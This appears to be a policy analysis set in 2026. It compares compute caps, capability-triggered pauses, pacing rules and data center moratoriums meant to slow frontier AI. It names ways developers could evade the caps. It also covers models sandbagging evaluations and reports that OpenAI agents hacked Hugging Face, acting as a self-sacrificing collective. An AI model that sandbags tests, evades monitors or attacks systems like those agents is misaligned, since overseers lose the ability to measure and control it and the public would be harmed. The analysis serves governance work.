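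Aguirre's narrower halt is easier to enforce than MIRI's, at least in its early years. A cheat would need more than 60,000 H100s to break Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but only 64 to break MIRI's. Governments have a good chance of finding the larger cluster, so Aguirre can plausibly promise light enforcement, while MIRI has to send inspectors after clusters that would fit in a garage.

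Scher acknowledges that small clusters would be hard to find. He hopes that most owners would obey a law requiring them to report their chips, and that whistleblowers would expose some of the rest. But each government would also have to convince the other that its police had really searched, and he worries that both might hold back some chips.

The table also shows that a country that openly quit the agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's cap in an afternoon and match Grok 4's training run in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running existing AI were worth having less warning if a country quit.

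### How fast does a cap wear out?

Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. After four years, the need would have fallen 81-fold, so a training run at a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To hold ability constant, the technical body would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, almost down to the level where monitoring now begins.

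The limit on hidden chips would lose its effect just as quickly. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. For that run to take a cheater four years again, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored clusters to a fifth of the computing power of one H100, so inspectors would have to search for gaming computers.

Computing power also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If training methods also improve threefold a year, training a model to a given level of ability would cost about 230 times less after four years.

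The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but it does little to confirm the figure because it too relies on a single 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from a blog post by Scher, his colleague at MIRI, about how quickly developers can catch up with abilities that somebody has already reached.

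| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total after four years | Cap that holds ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 6-fold | 1,296-fold | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 27 hours |
| 60-fold | 13 million-fold | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10 seconds |

The last row is absurd, which suggests that nobody should extend a sixtyfold rate over four years. But twofold and sixfold are both well within the range of serious estimates, and 16 hidden chips would need three months at the twofold rate but only a little over a day at the sixfold rate.

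A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain depends on the size of the training run. Two changes that helped large runs more than small ones could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. They were the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, developers who had to keep their runs small would gain less than threefold a year. The paper extrapolates to reach this result, so basing a cap on it would be risky, but the result is a good reason to treat the table as a forecast for a world without caps.

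### Other ways to get around a cap

Developers could also get around a cap on training by letting a model work longer on each question, though Aguirre's speed limit would restrict this somewhat. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities required huge amounts of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This is somewhat reassuring under MIRI's rules, which count anything above 16 chips as large, but less so under a looser system.

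If a law capped only the first stage of training, a company could stop just short of the cap and then use as much compute again on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting reinforcement learning as training. Some ambiguity would probably remain, because much of this stage consists of generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference from the outside.

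Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The second model can gain much of the first one's skill with a fraction of the compute. Under a cap, a developer could use an existing frontier model as the teacher and keep the new run below the limit. Distillation seldom produces a model much better than its teacher, so it mostly spreads existing abilities to models that take less compute to train. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse a run that relied on a stronger model's answers, but they would not see smaller runs.

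A cheat could also split one large run among many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to criminals who divide a bank deposit so that each part stays below the reporting limit. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, if they lost no time to slow connections. The chips would cost about $50 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

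Slow connections used to make it impractical to train large models across separate sites. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers did this with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if this trend continues, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over nearly all networked computers.

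Mueller's objection is strongest against a low cap. Splitting a run of 10²⁷ FLOP into groups of 16 chips would take thousands of sites even if the run lasted a year, and someone involved would surely reveal it. For lower caps, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. He admits that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

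### Why MIRI would also restrict research

MIRI proposes to counter this erosion by stopping the research that causes it. Its draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and only monitor the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Researchers could still build AI for specific uses such as drug discovery, as long as their work did not advance AI's general abilities.

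Scher and colleagues argue that lowering the cap every year, instead of restricting research, would end with governments monitoring home computers, which they consider both impractical and wrong. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After a discovery like that, the technical body might not learn that its cap was too high until somebody had trained a dangerous model under it.

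Lowering the cap would also be politically awkward. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A threefold cut each year would require a new concession from both governments every year, which either could veto, while the research ban would require one very large concession at the start.

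Scher argues that governments already ban fields of research, which many people think is impossible. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. American export law also forbids researchers to share some findings with foreigners.

These precedents are weaker than they seem. The nuclear secrecy rule may violate the First Amendment, and the courts have never settled whether it does. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. Export controls on cryptography, which the government loosened in 1996, may be the closest parallel to AI, because cryptography also had many commercial uses and private experts all over the world. Scher acknowledges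 the legal uncertainty and presents these cases only as evidence that a research ban is less outlandish than people think.

Verification is a harder problem, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors can look for chips and their power supply, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. The number of people involved is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. If many of them moved to a secret laboratory, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. The draft concedes that a handful of people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers might go undetected.

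Others fear that a state that tracks chips and questions scientists would abuse that power. MIRI replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps among fewer than ten people. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would see decades of surveillance for little benefit. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal authority and oversight by several countries, but do not work them out in detail.

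Aguirre's proposal does not include a general research ban. He accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may eventually stop being useful, but he values them for the time they would gain.

### When does a cap amount to a full halt?

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the leading companies and many of those behind them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With the research restrictions added, MIRI's plan is effectively a halt on frontier development. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would also stop the leaders, but would let others keep training models the size of DeepSeek-R1.

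The breadth of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap depends on when it takes effect. When Aguirre proposed it in 2025, no developer had used that much compute to train a model, so it would have stopped nobody at first. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they passed 10²⁷ FLOP about five months after Grok 4. The same cap adopted now would block the next model at any company that has kept up with that growth. Politicians who backed the cap as a limit for the distant future could end up voting on something much closer to a freeze.

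A fixed cap would also allow more capable models every year. If continued research made training three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10²⁵ FLOP about three and a half years after its release, and with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little under six. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could by the fourth year match a model trained with 160 times Grok 4's compute.

A government could prevent this by lowering the cap, but would gradually lose the advantage of starting high. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to hold ability constant. By then inspectors would need to look for the same small clusters that MIRI wants them to find from the start, and more of the chips would be in private hands.

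All of these estimates assume that humans do most of the research. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's more recent estimate of the pace at Anthropic makes that assumption doubtful. If it is wrong, a cap on new training would not stop existing models from doing the research that most weakens the cap. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

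## Can a pause be tied to what models can do?

A capability-triggered pause stops companies only once a model reaches a measured level of ability. Its main attraction is that ability tracks danger more closely than compute does. A compute cap applies equally to a protein model and a hacking model if each took 10²⁶ operations to train, and it doesn't cover a hacking model trained with less compute. A capability threshold would cover the hacking model however its developer trained it, so regulators would not have to lower the threshold whenever training became more efficient.

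A trigger also restricts nothing until a model reaches it. Companies that expect to stay below the threshold for years, or that doubt AI will ever be dangerous, can accept the rule without canceling any plans. The restrictions then take effect all at once, when the developer has already paid to train the model and customers may be waiting for it. The company therefore has a strong incentive to dispute that the model reached the threshold.

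### The 2023 argument for waiting

After the 2023 open letter, people who wanted a pause disagreed about whether it should begin immediately, as the letter asked, or depend on tests. One conditional version used tests from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, that checked whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. A developer would pause once its model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could resume after showing that the danger would not arise.

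A trigger like that is meant to go off early. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time completes all ten in only about 11% of attempts. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model, and a single escape could be enough, so the safety margin is smaller than the low success rate suggests.

Supporters of a conditional pause argued that safety researchers would learn more by studying stronger models. They expected evidence of danger to accumulate as models improved, which would make governments willing to pause for longer. They also expected wider support, because most people agree that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous, and because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. They conceded that a conditional pause was harder to explain and gave companies more details to manipulate. Critics replied that treaties take years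 to negotiate, so governments that waited for a test result would start too late.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now makes much the same argument about research in hindsight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the risks with the models available then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in about the summer of 2026, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

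### What became of the companies' promises

In the meantime, conditional pauses existed mainly as promises by the companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

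The policies did lead to some safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But adding protections is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and companies weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what others did, reasoning that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

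Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) contains a looser commitment. He believes AI can be built safely and adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise depends on what the company believes, so no outside test can trigger it.

Both companies weakened their promises out of concern about rivals. A law would remove much of that problem within one country, because it would bind every company there. But it would have to specify the trigger more precisely than the companies did.

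### What would the law measure?

A pause could be tied to the harm a model is expected to cause. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked to the press. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now.

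Officials have no test that predicts how much damage a model will do, so the dollar threshold is less precise than it looks. The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company's lawyers could cite the small loss to argue that a model falls below the threshold, while a regulator could cite Amodei's forecast to argue the opposite.

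A pause could also be tied to tests for specific abilities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Evaluators can at least run such tests on a finished model, but somebody still has to decide which score is too high.

### Slowing down by degrees

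Several recent proposals would slow AI progress as models become more capable, rather than set a single threshold, an approach their backers call "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the idea is popular for good reason but that nobody knows what it means in practice. This vagueness lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and lets supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

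The AI Futures Project tried to fill this gap in August 2026 with a series of options for the US government. The series would start with the simplest, a temporary pause, and move toward rules that work better but are harder to carry out.

One option is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. They would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5% would, for a total effect equivalent to a 10% share. Officials would measure how capable the companies' best models are, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

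The publication rule exists because auditors can't easily tell safety research from other research. A company that used its published share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then give the results to its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share only if the research seemed to be improving safety more than capabilities.

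Companies could also cheat through their customers. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. AI development would then be counted as customer service. To prevent this, the project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later worked out a version for the same organization. They would limit research that improves capabilities to a set share of a company's compute. In their made-up example of a company today, such research uses 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to arrange something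 more durable.

### The nine-month rule

As an alternative to regulating shares, the project suggests restricting which models may help with AI research. Its best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. A model completed in January could write software for customers right away, but could not help design its successor until October.

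How much this rule slows research depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, and researchers lose little. If AI has begun to improve itself quickly, the old model is far behind, and the rule slows research a great deal. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may therefore accept the rule, because they expect it to have little effect.

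The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably be able to use new models before the companies used them for research, which would give everyone else more warning of what was coming. The government could base the limit on a model's test scores instead of its age, but the project considers this more complicated.

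### A ceiling of 1% a month

The project's most ambitious option regulates risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would average their estimates and set a maximum allowed risk. A company could then go faster if it had strong evidence of safety, or lower its risk in ways other than slowing down, such as using a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

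The project illustrates what the ceiling might be with numbers it is highly uncertain about. It supposes that companies moving at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at that speed, and at about 40% if the companies work under the ceiling while the United States stays ahead of China. It concludes that with three frontier companies, the average risk would be roughly 1% a month.

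The figure makes sense as an allowance for each company. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company runs the same risk *r* every month, and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover throughout is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. For a total risk of 40%, that chance has to equal 0.6, so *r* is about 0.94%. For a total risk of 75%, *r* is about 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by a little over 60% to bring the total down from 75% to 40%.

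However, companies would take 18 months at full speed, and the ceiling is meant to make them take longer. The table shows what happens if the three companies use their full allowance for more than 18 months.

| Length of the period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.71% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |

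A monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit total risk unless somebody also limits the number of months. A regulator could lower the ceiling as the period grew longer, or cap each company's total risk for the whole period.

Assuming that the risks are independent raises the estimated total. Companies that use similar methods may share the same flaws. In the extreme case where all three companies fail together or not at all, a 1% monthly risk over 18 months gives a total risk of about 17%.

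The project admits that its 1% ceiling on risk is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the failure here is humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. The project would accept such a number only because it thinks the alternative is worse, and someone who put the risk of proceeding at full speed at 5% would find the calculation absurd.

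By November, members of the project opposed relying on this approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects assessors to fall back on unprincipled judgments and approve dangerous models under pressure. He prefers a stopgap that is easier to measure, such as a six-month version of the nine-month rule or a limit on research compute.

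### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic countries limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The November essay adds a more specific rule, under which a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

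Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. He does not want to ban all use of models in AI research, because companies have used them for minor research tasks for years. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, which works like a shorter version of the nine-month rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

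*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates roughly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

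On these estimates, the proposed wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks stopping is the only sensible choice, and likens Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

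The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could make the delay shorter still. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, a company could release a series of slightly better models without ever waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had served its waiting period, so that small gains would add up.

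### The SAFE AI Act

The closest proposal in Congress to a pause tied to what models can do is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on November 19, 2026. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws.

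A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and they conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

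A limit on the growth of capabilities is a threshold that rises over time. Companies might accept it more readily than a fixed stopping point, because models could keep improving indefinitely if they didn't improve too fast. But a company whose training run went better than expected could use up a year's permitted growth at once and be left with a model it might not be allowed to use. CAISI could avoid this by limiting inputs such as compute, but it would then be running something close to a compute cap.

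The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, which is as long as the AI Futures Project's example allows for AI to progress from automating coding to outperforming the top experts.

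### Can tests catch a dangerous model?

Any rule based on what models can do gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. A company could train a model to do badly on particular tests, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by training the model briefly on the tested skill, because a model that already has the skill should recover it quickly. AI auditors could also search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to fail. These checks require much more access than an ordinary test, and it is less clear that they would work on a model that understood the test and was trying to fail it.

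Tests also become less useful as models improve. The project suggests measuring general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to place models and tests on a common scale. If a model has ability *C* and a test has difficulty *D*, the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model four points above the test's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one six points above should score 99.8%. A few faulty questions would hide that difference, so the test could no longer show which model was more capable.

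Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of harder tests, and must keep some of them private so that companies can't train on the answers. But the hardest tests are expensive to write because few people can check the answers, and each time a company runs a private test on its own computers, the test becomes less secret. A general index can also miss a specific danger. If a model became much better at designing viruses but no better at anything else, its overall score might barely change, so the project suggests giving more weight to risky abilities, particularly automating AI research.

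Outsiders can't test a model they don't know about, and companies often use models internally before releasing them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But evaluators who see only the projects they are shown could miss a secret one. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals, and that an independent auditor check the records. They count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety, but admit the boundary is hard to define.

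The AI Futures Project expects companies to press auditors for favorable results, and warns that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about compute shares would be harder to misuse in this way because anyone with access to the records could check the numbers. The project also expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the US government would have choosing its own.

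The hardest problem is that tests can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it. The developer can then withhold the model, but a thief could still steal its weights. Westover thinks AI companies' security is poor enough that foreign governments could also steal the methods for building such a model. He compares waiting for the danger point to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

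Regulators could act earlier. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model, and the AI Futures Project says they may need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. Regulators could also set the threshold well below the level they fear, but the trigger would then lose its appeal, because companies would have to stop sooner and with less evidence that they needed to.

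### The danger below the threshold

A threshold for a single model may miss what many models can do together. According to Amodei, the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Evaluators who tested one agent at a time might not have predicted this.

Less dramatic harms would also continue, since people could use permitted models for fraud or smaller cyberattacks, and companies could use them to replace workers. Liability law would address some of these harms. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay.

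Research below the threshold would also continue. During the pause, companies could develop better training methods on permitted models, buy more chips and gather data. If the government then lifted the pause, or a newly elected administration stopped enforcing it, companies could pass the threshold much faster than they had approached it.

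## What would a halt on all frontier development involve?

Under a capability trigger, companies can keep preparing for the next model while they wait. A halt on all frontier development would stop those preparations too, though people could keep using existing models.

### What the halt has to cover

A rule that covered only large training runs would leave out much of frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as pretraining improves, so the limits would hold back pretraining, but Pachocki acknowledges that they would miss advances made outside it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example with a very capable model that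 never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit.

A full halt therefore has to include post-training. It also has to include models that a company uses only internally, because a ban on releases would let the company keep building better models and using them for its own research. It has to cover experiments too, because a company that kept running them during a halt would come out of it with better methods for training its next model.

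The simplest version of a frontier halt regulates only how companies use their chips. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and also restricts what researchers may study and publish.

### All computing power to customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause, would cover internal models as well as released ones. Each company could use its compute only for inference for outside customers, and any chips those customers didn't need would have to sit idle. A company could keep selling its chatbot and coding tools, but it could not pretrain or refine models, run experiments or use its own models for research.

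During the halt, a company like OpenAI, which used about half its 2025 compute for R&D, would have roughly twice as much compute to offer customers. Prices would probably fall, so customers could afford to let a model work longer on each question. Existing models would then give somewhat better answers without further training.

The project thinks the government could order this pause today with almost no preparation. It regards the pause as a stopgap until officials can run one of its other plans, which let training resume, and it might skip the pause if catastrophic abilities seemed far enough away. Its members at first disagreed about whether to start strong restrictions immediately. By December 1, however, Lifland was writing on the project's behalf that the best course was to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. If China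 then refused a deal, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

### Why the broad rule is simple to check

To enforce this rule, an inspector only has to check whether an outside customer requested the work a chip is doing. If nobody did, the company has broken the rule, even if its model is weak and its intentions are harmless. The inspector doesn't have to judge how close a project has come to superintelligence or trust a capability test.

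The rule also makes reinforcement learning easier to distinguish from inference than a compute cap does. An auditor with the company's records can tell them apart without watching network traffic, because reinforcement learning for the company's own next model has no customer.

The AI Futures Project would give auditors about the same access as privileged employees, so they could confirm that work listed as customer service was really customer service. It thinks interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh enough. It also wants the government to fund software that could prove what a company's computers had done, with proof the company could not fake without physically tampering with its data centers.

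A halt on all frontier development is a simple rule only if it has no exceptions. Most people who favor one would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If companies may train these systems, auditors have to tell biology models from general-purpose ones, and companies have a reason to blur the difference.

Safety research raises the same difficulty, so although the project would like to set aside compute for it, the simplest version does not. This is a serious drawback, because a strict 100% rule would leave Anthropic's own safety team with no chips for studying today's models. Outside researchers could buy access to the models, but customers normally get only a model's answers, not the weights they would need to study its internal workings.

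The government would also have to decide who the rule applies to. If it named five companies, their engineers could leave and start another, but a rule for everyone who trains a model would cover students. The government could avoid both problems by covering anyone who trains models above a certain size, but inspectors would then have to find hidden computing clusters, as they would under a compute cap.

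### What would still get through

The project concedes that a pause would not stop companies from stockpiling training data or finding ways to run models with less computing power. If engineers halved the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers once the pause ended. The project answers that companies would still have no way to train a frontier model during the pause.

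Another possible gap is that rival companies could buy access to each other's models. The project's ban on buying AI-generated data deals with the most direct way of turning sales into research, but an engineer at one company could still pay for a rival's model and ask it to plan the experiments she meant to run after the pause. It is unclear whether this advice would count as AI-generated data.

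A long halt would also let chips pile up. The project calls this compute "dry tinder", because companies could turn all of it to research as soon as the halt ended and make very rapid progress. If the compute available for a training run kept growing fivefold a year, a company leaving a one-year halt could begin with a run five times the size of the one it had canceled. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this buildup under an international agreement. It considers the problem less pressing for a pause in the United States alone, which could not last as long.

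### Banning new data centers instead

A ban on building data centers has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It would keep companies from accumulating more chips but let them train any model on the chips they already had. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to impose such a ban on March 25, 2026. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI until democracy can catch up. More than 100 communities had passed local moratoriums by then. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

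The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 20 megawatts can power about 20,000 H100s, which would need about 19 months to match Grok 4's training run.

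Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that many ordinary cloud and business data centers share these features, and that AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. The bill would therefore stop a lot of construction that has little to do with frontier AI.

Builders could not start new AI data centers or finish those under construction. They could not upgrade existing ones either, though the bill doesn't say whether replacing old chips with new ones is an upgrade. If it is, the ban would hold each site's computing power at about its present level; otherwise, companies could install faster chips every few years. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, makes the scope less clear because it describes a ban on constructing or upgrading "all new AI data center projects" and doesn't mention existing ones.

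The moratorium has no end date. It could end only after Congress passed laws under which federal officials approve AI products before release and workers share in the wealth that AI creates. Those laws would also have to ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that local communities can reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The Department of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits conditional on compliance.

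The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country's laws meet all of those conditions, so American chip companies could sell almost no AI chips abroad. If installing new chips in the United States also counted as an upgrade, these companies would have almost no market left for their AI chips.

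ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence but opposes the moratorium. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies already have a huge number of data centers and would put the money they saved into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. They also argue that American companies could build in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, and that Chinese companies would carry on regardless.

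Their other objection is that the ban amounts to unilateral disarmament. They would have the United States ban superintelligence without waiting for other countries, because they think an uncontrollable system threatens whichever country builds it. But they would restrict data centers only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, because data centers also support the armed forces, science and the economy.

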